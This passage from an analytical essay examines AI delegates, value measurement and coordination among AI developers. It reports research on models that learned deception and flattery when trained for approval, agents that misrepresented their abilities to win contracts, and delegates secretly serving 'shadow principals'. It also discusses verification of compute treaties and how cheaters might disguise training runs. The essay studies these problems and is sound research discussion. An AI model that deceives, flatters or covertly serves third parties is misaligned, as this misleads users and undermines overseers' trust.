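| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but from low levels. In sales, Llama made about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated checks of the same messages. The increase in deception is much clearer for Qwen on social media, while Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

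The simulated audience also affects the results. When El and Zou described its members by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its persuasiveness carried over to humans. But the participants didn't buy the products, whereas real customers can return a disappointing watch case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

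Later work suggests that deception helps agents more once they have learned how to use it. *Evolving Deception* (2026), in which agents competed for contracts, reports that explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive without helping them win. But according to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents in *Evolving Deception* that could rewrite their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. In the newer paper's own market, some agents drifted towards shorter and less accurate work, although nobody had told them how payment was decided.

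If two equally good sellers both train for approval, each again wins half the contests, and the extra deception remains. They would lose little by agreeing to be truthful, but they would gain from it only if deception was driving customers out of the market. If exaggeration brought in more customers overall, the sellers would do better by agreeing to exaggerate.

### What a price leaves out

Delegates that bargain with money use willingness to pay as a proxy for how much something matters to each person, but willingness to pay also depends heavily on wealth. Suppose an extra dollar matters eight times as much to a family earning $25,000 as to one earning $200,000. The richer family will ask eight times as much money to accept the same harm. If a truck's fumes would do three times as much harm to the poorer family's child, the richer family might ask $8 to let it pass and the poorer family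 $3, so the truck would take the poorer family's street.

That family prefers the money to clean air, so forbidding the sale without changing anything else would make it worse off. The unfairness comes from the incomes the families had before the bargain. But if trucks have the right to pass, the poorer family has to pay for clean air. It can offer only about $3, so a truck whose detour costs $5 drives past, and the family gets neither clean air nor money.

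Krier's vouchers would help poor families pay for a delegate, but wouldn't give them more money to bid with. He also proposes equal votes on community questions, which would remove the advantage of wealth but ignore how much each person cares. For example, thirty-nine households that want faster deliveries could outvote the one whose child has asthma.

A person's price can also depend on who starts with the right. People often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Say the truck's detour costs $10, and a resident would pay up to $5 for a quiet street but would demand at least $15 to give up an existing right to quiet. The truck drives through if its operator starts with the right to use the street, and takes the detour if the resident starts with the right to quiet. Free bargaining doesn't settle which outcome is better.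 Krier leaves open whether delegates should correct this tendency or represent it faithfully.

Some choices are poor evidence of what a person values, even when money is no obstacle. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with addiction, impulse and social pressure. It also describes how some of what a person wants is lost at each step as their wish for connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for its investors.

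A gambler might pay $50 at midnight to keep playing and wish the next morning that he had paid $30 to be locked out. An AI delegate that learned from his spending would bid to keep him playing. Economists have tried to handle such cases by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which conditions to exclude already requires a view of what is good for the person, which preferences alone can't supply.

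Bargaining could sometimes help people overcome their habits. Krier imagines a health insurer offering a customer a lower premium if she lets her delegate discourage sugary purchases. He expects a soft-drink company to respond with a discount on a healthier drink. The company might instead offer her a discount on a sugary drink late in the evening, when she usually gives in. Whether the delegate should accept depends on which of her preferences it is supposed to serve.

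### Those who cannot bargain

Future generations can't make offers. Suppose the owners of two farms share an underground water supply and agree to pump more slowly so that it lasts for their lifetimes. The agreement may help later generations too, but only as far as the owners' interests extend. If running the supply dry would do $1 million of damage in a hundred years, an owner who discounts the future at 5% a year would pay only about $7,600 today to prevent it.

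Someone could appoint a delegate for the people who will live there later. But the delegate would have only as much money as people alive today chose to give it. It would also have to guess what those future residents would want, and they could never correct it.

Animals have preferences that people can observe, but they own nothing and can't sign contracts. If larger cages add 30 cents to the cost of a dozen eggs and customers will pay only 10 cents extra, there is no deal, however much the hens would gain. The 10 cents measures the customers' sympathy for hens, which may be very different from how much the hens value the space.

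An agreement among egg producers could help or harm the hens even if the producers never considered them. If producers agreed to keep fewer hens in each barn to push up the price of eggs, the hens would have more room. But if farms had been improving conditions to compete for customers who care about the hens, the producers might agree to stop making those improvements. A law could set a minimum cage size for the hens' sake, but its drafters would still need a way to judge how much space the hens need.

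## Whether AI can supply better measures

The drafters might ask an AI system to watch hens in barns of different sizes and estimate how much space they need. Some writers hope that AI could do something similar for people, by working out what they value and writing it into contracts, laws and delegates' instructions. But this hope may be circular. The charge rests on four premises:

1. Coordination improves only what its terms count.
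2. The economy's present terms miss much of what people value.
3. Better terms need measures that track what people value.
4. Developers train and select AI systems on proxies, such as users' ratings.

If all four hold, an economy that lacks good measures needs them before coordination can repair it, and nobody can rely on AI to supply them.

The first premise is too strong. OPEC kept carbon out of the atmosphere without measuring it, and the automation pact protected workers' pay because the owners wanted to protect their own sales. But outsiders can't rely on such benefits, because they were accidental.

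The second premise is truer of attention than of prices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots side by side, then compared several ways of telling which one each person liked best. The chatbot people rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for per week 72% of the time. The chatbot they spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The subscriptions were hypothetical, and neither a rating nor a price shows whether a chatbot is good for someone in the long run. Still, a company that makes its money from attention would have learned much less about what these people liked than one that charged them.

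Some platforms could probably rank posts by something better without losing much engagement. Duskin, Fish and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to randomly assign 9,386 social media users to their usual feed or one of five alternatives. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but not on Twitter, and that the average across all three did not change. He speculates that Twitter had made its feed so infuriating that users found the alternatives a relief. A platform in that position does not need an agreement with its competitors to stop ranking by engagement. Facebook and Reddit might need one, since whichever changed first could lose some of its users' time to the other.

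### Values with reasons attached

Edelman and colleagues give the most developed answer to the charge of circularity. They propose aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, which they call full-stack alignment. The "stack" runs from individual users up through software and companies to markets and governments. Information about what users value is lost on the way up. If a company measures users' wish for connection by quarterly revenue, it can't distinguish someone who made three friends from someone who scrolled alone until two in the morning. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, a summary from the research group where Edelman works, describes the same loss in hospitals, where a patient's well-being becomes a list of billable procedures.

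Edelman and colleagues think the usual ways of recording values make this worse. A ranking of preferences leaves out people's reasons. For example, one group may rank free speech above content moderation because it worries about finding the truth, while another ranks them the other way round because it worries about people's safety. The groups could discuss both concerns, but from the rankings alone they seem to differ only in taste.

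Plain text can include reasons, but often doesn't. Suppose a developer tells an AI system to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could help her pass by answering, help her learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify which. If the developer later adds "but be safe", the system might start refusing all medical questions. People can also write slogans, which may show which side they are on more clearly than what they care about.

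The proposed alternative is a thick model of value, a structured description of what people care about and why. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. A model might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude "acquiring wealth". It might also require that a value be linked to real choices or practices, or that it hold up across different people and situations. Another possible test is whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting something the old one overlooked.

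One version records what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, Edelman uses the example of hiring. Someone new to it would be glad to learn from a better judge of people, so how they choose staff expresses a value. A preference for vanilla ice cream is different, because the person doesn't want a mentor to improve their taste. Edelman doesn't object to writing values down, but thinks people need a theory of what a value is to know how much to write.

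The institute tried this version on a real dispute in 2023, in a first trial with 500 Americans. Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began with a position such as "don't do it" but, after further questions, talked about whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience or connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and software combined their judgements into a "moral graph" of the values people thought wisest in each situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% called the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

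That is encouraging, since the question usually divides people. But a sense of fairness is also a form of approval, and people may approve of a summary because an AI system worded it well. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation, it is hard to tell what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

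They would also use these models in negotiation. On the show, Edelman imagines the owner of an event space near Berlin who cares about farming methods that restore the soil. Her agent has information about her values as well as her prices, so it can find a group that teaches such methods and offer it a lower rent than other groups would pay. The owner then gets a tenant whose work she wants to support.

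Rutt objected that a rival's agent could invent a history of farming workshops, complete with fake websites. Edelman agreed that such a system needs ways to verify claims, but said many other people were working on them. Edelman and colleagues also hope that agents could commit to shared values, which would cover situations that no contract provides for. Such a promise can be enforced by contract only if someone can check it, and they list as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming to hold principles.

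### What AI can infer

An AI system can't write a good description of someone's values if it misunderstands those values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options. By coincidence, they have all been family doctors. An assistant that understood her reasons would suggest any doctor who explains things well, but one that noticed only the doctors' specialty might keep suggesting family doctors.

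One study tested whether AI models infer a user's values or only the superficial features of the user's choices. It showed nine models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a value always appeared alongside a superficial feature such as formal language. It then put the value in one option and the feature in the other, and asked which the user would pick. The models picked the option with the value only 30% of the time. More examples made no difference, and an instruction to follow the deeper value raised the figure only to 33%.

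The test was deliberately hard. The earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well, so picking the superficial feature was not strictly a mistake. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a separate check, models were highly accurate when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. This supports one part of the case for thick models, that a delegate should have its user's reasons in writing instead of guessing them from past choices.

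Kirk and colleagues tested how well AI could stand in for particular people. They gave GPT-4o each participant's background, values and written wishes for how AI should behave. GPT-4o then read that person's four conversations and predicted how they would rank the chatbots. It correctly predicted the person's favourite 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. When GPT-4o also had to hold the conversations itself, accuracy fell to 32%.

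Across the whole group, though, the stand-ins' preferences closely matched the real ones, with a correlation of at least 0.98, because individual errors largely cancelled out. So an AI system might give a legislature an accurate account of what people prefer overall and still represent any one of them poorly. Training on each person's own past ratings also added little. People chose the personalised chatbot's first reply 31.8% of the time and the reply of a chatbot trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time.

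People's values may be easier to infer than their favourites, provided that the values come up in conversation. In *AI and My Values* (2026), an AI system's estimates of people's values from casual chats correlated at about 0.58 with their answers to an established survey. When participants compared the two sets of results without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey's described them better and 25% chose the AI's. The AI did worst on values that the chats hadn't covered. A delegate could ask about those, and *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varied widely by task.

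When a delegate doesn't know what its user wants, it may choose by its own tastes instead. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied questions with no right answer, such as what to name a child. Models had strong, repeatable preferences about things like an option's length, sound and place in the alphabet. One person might never notice the effect, but if ten million people used the same model, its tastes would push them all in the same direction.

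### Paying for benefit

Even an accurate account of what people value changes nothing until somebody gets paid for acting on it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* proposes a body that would buy on behalf of many customers and pay suppliers according to how much the customers benefited. For car repairs, it would work like this:

1. An AI assessor asks drivers what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good.
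2. The intermediary groups drivers with similar cars and needs.
3. Garages bid for each group. A confident garage accepts a low minimum payment in return for a high maximum if the cars run well.
4. The intermediary assigns each group to a garage, based on the bids and on past results.
5. An insurer or lender pays the garage something in advance, since nobody will know for months how well the cars run.

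Contracts like this already exist for aircraft maintenance, where airlines pay for the hours a plane is able to fly, and for cloud computing, where payment depends on the service staying available. The institute thinks they remain rare because they require a measurable benefit, inexpensive checks, and two parties with roughly equal information. It expects AI to help with all three by interviewing customers at little cost and acting as a neutral assessor.

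Edelman's example is 10,000 people who use an AI assistant to learn. Suppose each pays $20 a month and the company can tune the assistant in three ways. An engaging version keeps the most subscribers, a demanding one teaches the most, and a flattering one makes people feel they have learned. The intermediary offers the company $10 a month for every enrolled user in place of the subscription, plus $20 for each user who tells the assessor that the assistant helped.

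| Version | Subscribers who stay | Users it helps | Users who say it helped | Income per user from subscriptions | Income per user from the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 95% | 30% | 30% | $19 | $16 |
| Demanding | 85% | 60% | 60% | $17 | $22 |
| Flattering | 90% | 30% | 70% | $18 | $24 |

With subscriptions, the company builds the engaging version. If the demanding version were the only alternative, the contract would work very well. Users would pay an average of $3 more a month, and 3,000 more people would learn something. But the flattering version earns the company even more under the contract, and it helps no more people than the engaging one. The contract has replaced one proxy, time spent, with another, what people tell an interviewer. If the assessor tested users instead, the flattering version would earn $16 and the company would build the demanding one. A test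 can measure whether someone has learned Spanish verbs, but it is hard to think of one for personal growth.

In one respect, the intermediary reverses the charge of circularity, because it needs coordination to measure anything. The institute points out that Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each, even if every customer has a capable agent. But it might negotiate with 10,000 customers at once, and AI can make it easy to find and sign up that many people. Better measures and better coordination could therefore develop together. The intermediary would also face the familiar free-rider problem. If the company improved the assistant for everyone, a user could stay out of the contract, save $3 a month and still get the better version.

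Edelman goes further on the show and suggests that races to the bottom happen because markets respond to inaccurate measures of what people want. Rutt describes cereal makers who began by selling health food. One added sugar, children pestered their parents for the sweeter cereal, and the others had to follow. Edelman replies that many families regret the result, so their purchases are a poor guide to what they want. If cereal makers were paid for providing what families value, they would no longer be rewarded for adding sugar.

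This may be right about cereal, but it doesn't fit the shirt makers. The numbers in their table already included the owners' wish to treat workers well, and each owner still did better by cutting wages. Their customers may really want cheap shirts. Even with perfect measures, the owners would still need a pact to stop cutting wages.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test an intermediary on 200 people in the summer of 2025, matching them with social events and paying organisers according to how much participants benefited. That August it was still looking for testers. On an undated funding page, *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, the institute describes the trial as well under way and promises early results. It says intermediaries should be audited nonprofits that compete for members and publish their methods. Edelman admits on the show that a successful intermediary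 could become very powerful, and that someone might then copy it without the safeguards.

### Flattery

A flattering assistant is a realistic worry. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system and chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a flattering model 6–9% more than one that didn't flatter. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which agreeable models made people more certain of their views, yet people rated them as less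 biased.

Developers who train models on such judgements will tend to get more flattery, much as El and Zou's models learned to deceive when trained for an audience's approval. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on people's ratings raised flattery by half a point on a ten-point scale. It also made the chatbots wordier and more likely to act like a friend.

But the ratings had some value, since specific, concrete answers raised them about twice as much as flattery did, and training made answers more specific too. Kirk and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-5.4, to detect the flattery. Its developers had presumably trained it on proxies as well, yet it could measure a fault that had raised the ratings. The fourth premise is therefore true but proves less than it seems to. A flawed training method is a reason to check an AI system's measurements against independent evidence, but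 it doesn't make them wrong.

People's considered statements may be one source of such evidence. Two years after describing how they wanted AI to behave, 92% of Kirk and colleagues' participants agreed that the description still fitted. Participants were also much more comfortable with systems that learned from what they said or rated than with ones that inferred their wishes from their background or chat history. However, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer when they use it. A delegate that followed its user's stated wishes would then sometimes annoy the user, who could be won over by a rival that didn't follow them.

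### Whom a delegate serves

A delegate may understand its user perfectly and still serve someone else, such as the company that built the model, the platform that runs it or an advertiser. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call these other parties "shadow principals". Users may not know about these interests, and the better a delegate has served users in the past, the less they will think to check.

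Advertising through an AI system can be very effective. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Many more people chose a sponsored book when an AI system promoted it in conversation than when it appeared prominently in search results. The researchers then let people keep their book or take $1 instead. Those whom the AI had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep their book, so this measure didn't show that the persuasion left them worse off.

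A delegate can steer someone without lying. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate, balanced answer can still lead the user towards what an advertiser wants, for example through the follow-up questions it suggests. An auditor who only checked whether each statement was accurate would miss this.

Krier accepts that nobody can guarantee a delegate will be faithful. He compares demanding a guarantee to asking, after the invention of writing, how to ensure that whatever people write is true. He expects people to start with small matters, such as the office thermostat or household chores, and to trust delegates with more as they prove useful. Since users could change provider very easily, he thinks "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned".

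*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) gives some support to the idea that AI can supply better measures. It argues that a general assistant is behaving as it should when it compares brands or tells buyers that nothing meets their needs. Merchants who want a salesperson can run a separate agent that openly works for them. But *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict that no technical standard can resolve. Publishers want agents to show their adverts, the companies that run the agents want to make money too, and users would rather see no adverts.

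Competition can reward faithful delegates only if users can tell which ones are faithful. Suppose a delegate takes a hidden 2% on everything it buys, and the prices of similar purchases vary by about 20% for ordinary reasons. A user would need about 800 purchases through that delegate and another 800 through an honest rival to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The employees in Anthropic's trading experiment mostly missed a much larger difference. And if users judge loyalty by how well a delegate seems to understand them, competition will favor delegates that flatter them.

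A consumer group could make those 1,600 purchases in a week. It could also give both delegates the same shopping list, which would remove most of the variation and reveal the 2% much sooner. Stocker and Lehr call for this kind of shared measurement because people will not detect such problems on their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding conversational agents to the legal duties of a trustee. The agents would have to disclose conflicts of interest and could not use what they learned about users against them. Courts would need evidence from such tests to enforce these duties.

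Switching may also be harder than Krier expects. A delegate that has spent five years learning someone's habits is hard to replace, and Stocker and Lehr warn that memory could become a new way to lock customers in. Krier wants users to control the profile that their delegate builds, and his argument could still hold if they had a right to take that profile to a competitor.

The other side of a deal also needs to know whom a delegate serves. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) adds that a company's own staff will try to influence its agents. For example, a worker might hide how much time a new part would save so that the agent doesn't order it.

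### Working with rough measures

People often make good decisions without a full account of what they value. If a mediator offers firm B's owner a package of cash, orders and machine time, she can compare it with having no deal and refuse. This veto protects her from any deal she recognises as worse than what she has. It doesn't protect people outside the deal, and it is little use to households that each receive 5 cents from a passing truck, because nobody will review thousands of such payments.

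A rough score can also be good enough, up to a point, for a mediator that searches for the best package. Suppose the packages' true values to the owner are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mediator's score has a correlation of 0.6 with them. The best-scoring package out of 1,000 is then worth 1.94 on average. A perfect score would find one worth 3.24 on average, so the rough score achieves 60% of the possible gain.

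The result changes if someone designs packages to fool the mediator. Suppose one package in 100 is worth –2 to the owner but scores higher than any honest package.

| Packages searched | Average worth if all are honest | Average worth if 1 in 100 is a trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | –0.02 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.50 | –0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | –2.00 |

More searching always helps when all the packages are honest. If some are tricks, a short search helps somewhat, but a long one will almost certainly end with a trick. A careful owner would veto it and be back at 0. The third premise is therefore too strong when errors are innocent, but close to true when people can profit from them. In that case, a more powerful AI mediator makes the problem worse.

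Coarse limits are often harder to exploit, because they leave less to interpret. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. They didn't have to agree on what security was worth, and they could count each other's silos by satellite. The limit held, but the agreement did not count warheads, and both sides fitted more of them to each missile. Their 1991 treaty limited warheads too.

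That correction took nineteen years. Suppose a measure captures 80% of what people want when it is new and loses 10 percentage points a year as people learn to game it. It would capture 75% on average if someone restored it every year, but only 55% if they restored it every five years. Edelman and colleagues complain that democratic feedback takes years or decades while technology changes much faster. AI could speed up that feedback by making it cheap to interview thousands of people about how a rule is working.

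Each revision of a measure needs evidence beyond the control of the people gaming it. A school could check what its pupils can do two years after the exam. A gambler's regret the next morning is better evidence than the bets he placed the night before. But users' later judgements of an AI assistant are also suspect, because a year of flattery may change what they think of that year. Random assignment, as in Duskin and colleagues' experiment, would help. If researchers gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, they could compare the two halves' exam results, friendships or debts without asking anyone whether the assistant had helped.

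The charge of circularity is therefore weakest where the parties already know what they want and can see whether they got it. The shirt makers only need to count wages, and a family can tell whether trucks still drive past. The charge is strongest for products such as AI companions, social feeds and health advice, which help or harm people slowly, can change how users judge them, and come from companies that hold most of the evidence. A detailed contract that pays for a high score could do more damage there than a crude rule that someone revises often. The people who will depend on the farms' underground water in a hundred years can't veto a bad deal or report its effects today, so nothing can correct an AI system's estimate of what they would want.

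## The race among AI developers as a test

Forethought's most urgent reason for wanting better coordination is the race among AI developers. The race has few parties and an enormous prize, and its dangers extend to everyone else. The leading American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Meta and several Chinese developers are also competing, and the US and Chinese governments each worry that the other country will win.

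The competitors could agree to a pause, in which nobody trains a more capable model for some months. They could also cap the computing power used in any one training run, or adopt shared safety standards, such as tests that every new model must pass before release. Under any of these agreements, a company that kept its word while a rival cheated could lose its customers and its best researchers. A government in the same position could face an adversary with much better cyberweapons. And if the cheater's model got out of control, those who had kept the agreement would suffer along with everyone else.

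### The risk and the prize

These companies can already talk to each other easily. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. By then, OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) describes private discussions about a new safety body.

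Executives who can phone one another don't need AI delegates to introduce them. If they can't reach a deal, it is more likely because they disagree about the danger or don't trust one another.

Suppose two equally matched laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If both go slowly, there is no risk of catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is some risk of a catastrophe, which would wipe out the prize and cost each laboratory's owner 100. A laboratory that races alone wins 90% of the time if there is no catastrophe. The table shows an owner's average payoff at two estimates of the risk.

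| | Owner thinks the risk is 10% | Owner thinks the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| The owner races and the rival slows down | 71 | 33 |
| Both race | 35 | 5 |
| The owner slows down and the rival races | –1 | –23 |

An owner who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is in the shirt makers' position, and only a penalty would stop them from racing. An owner who puts it at 30% would rather slow down as long as the rival does too, so good inspectors might be enough. Owners start to prefer a mutual slowdown at a risk of about 21%, or about 4% if a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000 instead of 100. An owner who sees no risk gains nothing from a pact and would join only if paid.

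Evidence about the risk may therefore help companies reach a deal more than better bargaining would. AI could help by running the same tests on every company's models, although an owner who expects to win the race has a motive to doubt the results.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. But in both columns of the table, an owner does worse by slowing down alone than by racing alongside the rival. So a company could refuse the dare and still be sincere about the danger.

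*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different doubt, that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A pact that preserves the current gaps between companies protects the leader's advantage, while one that lets the others catch up removes it. The companies could agree completely about the danger and still fight over which kind of pact to adopt.

### How much time a lead buys

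In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He is asking developers to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models.

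Amodei acknowledges that the second step has a limit. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers will overtake them. Suppose the lead is eight months. At half speed, it lasts 16 months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 32. Either way, the American companies can stay ahead only if they reach each level of capability no more than eight months later than they would have without the pact.

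Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" to work on safety, so an eight-month lead would not be enough. The companies would have more time if Chinese developers depended partly on copying American models, because a slowdown would then delay those developers too. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could also lengthen the lead. Amodei wants the United States to keep these restrictions while it seeks an agreement with China (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Doing both may be hard, because the restrictions give China a reason to think the agreement is meant to keep it behind.

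### Binding a laboratory or a state

A bond could bind the seven automating firms, but for AI developers it would have to be enormous. At a risk of 10%, an owner gains 21 by breaking a mutual slowdown. If the whole prize of 100 is worth $1 trillion, the bond must exceed $210 billion. That is more than seven times the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, at a minimum, in private funding in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The threat of later punishment may also fail, because the winner might become too powerful to punish.

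A law would bind every developer in a country, including those that would rather stay out of a pact. Amodei suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. The law could not bind developers abroad, and a later government could repeal it.

States have no court above them, so they would need some other commitment device, possibly controls built into chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, draws on earlier work about such controls. For example, a chip might work in a large cluster only if both governments had recently renewed its licence. This would make cheating difficult, not just punishable. But a government that expected a conflict would be unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that its adversary could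 switch off.

### Counting chips

Large training runs are harder to hide than most secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and looks for verification methods that would succeed even against a state determined to hide its activity.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 10²¹ in a month, so a run at that limit takes about 95,000 chip-months. A developer with 32,000 chips could finish it in three months, while a secret site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years.

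Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several ways of checking, which could also serve a future treaty:

| Method | How established it is | How invasive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the site | Established | Invasive |
| Inspectors watch by remote video | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up |
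| An auditor directs a live video tour | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Novel | Not invasive |

The last method relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. In that time, it can travel about 1,000 km through optical fibre, and no more than 1,500 km by any route. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

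Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses an agreement that would let the owners of known chips keep running existing models but not train large new ones. Training can be hard to distinguish from running a model. In much of today's training, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, so most of the work looks like ordinary use.

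*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's work without inspecting each chip. Inspectors would record a fingerprint and time for all the data that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator would declare what work it did and later have to show, on request, that it matches the recorded traffic. If everything matches, the inspectors can conclude that the data centre did no undeclared work. This avoids a weakness of the enclaves in the automation pact, which required trust in a processor that the other side supplied.

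The inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the declared work. If they repeat 1% of jobs, and a developer has disguised a banned training run as 300 ordinary jobs, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one false job. If the developer has disguised a research experiment as ten jobs, the chance is only about 10%.

Another approach measures the electricity a chip draws, which varies with the work it does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip fitted with current sensors, including some taken while training was hidden inside work declared as ordinary use. That is the right kind of evasion to test, but a laboratory experiment on one chip falls far short of a system that works across tens of thousands of chips while their owner tries to defeat it.

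Governments could send inspectors to count chips now, but most methods for checking what the chips are doing are still experimental. These methods can alert the other parties to a breach but can't punish it, and those parties then have to decide whether to start racing again.

### What a treaty can name

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful as researchers found ways to train models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years the secret site with 1,000 chips would need one year instead of eight to reach the same capability. A cap on computing power would also give developers more reason to look for such methods.

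A treaty could also restrict research. This would need far more monitoring, because experiments may use few chips and, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes, inspectors can't see what happens in small secret data centres. The paper also finds it hard to say which research to ban. To restrict improvements in training data, it considers limiting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it covers. These limits are easier to check than whether a data set makes a model dangerous, but a developer could work around each of them.

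Safety is even harder to write into a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule that developers must test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes checks that the results of such tests are authentic. Inspectors could then confirm that the developer tested the right model and reported its real score, but not that a model with a good score was safe. Developers would also have a reason to train models to score well on the test.

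A treaty can specify a number of chips, a size of training run, a waiting period before release, or a right for inspectors to enter. Amodei wants companies to take "adequate time" to make a model safe, but a treaty can't usefully require that unless it also specifies who decides what is adequate. A crude cap that is revised often would probably work better than a detailed definition of safety. Each revision would need the parties' agreement, and they might disagree more by then, so they should settle the revision process in advance.

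### A language model as mediator

A company might be willing to pause for six months but afraid to tell its rivals so, in case they took it as a sign of weakness. Some advocates of AI-assisted coordination would have the companies tell a language model instead. The model would run in a secure enclave, and the talks might go like this:

1. Every company checks the mediator's program and instructions.
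2. Each company sends an encrypted statement of what it would do and on what conditions. One might offer to halt training runs above a certain size if three named rivals did too, with an exception for safety research.
3. The mediator looks for terms that satisfy all the statements. If two companies define safety research differently, it suggests wording that both could accept.
4. It announces either the terms or that it found no deal, and the enclave deletes the statements. If the talks fail, nobody learns who refused.

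Older cryptographic methods can also combine secrets without revealing them, but the parties have to specify the exact calculation beforehand. A language model can handle conditions written in ordinary words.

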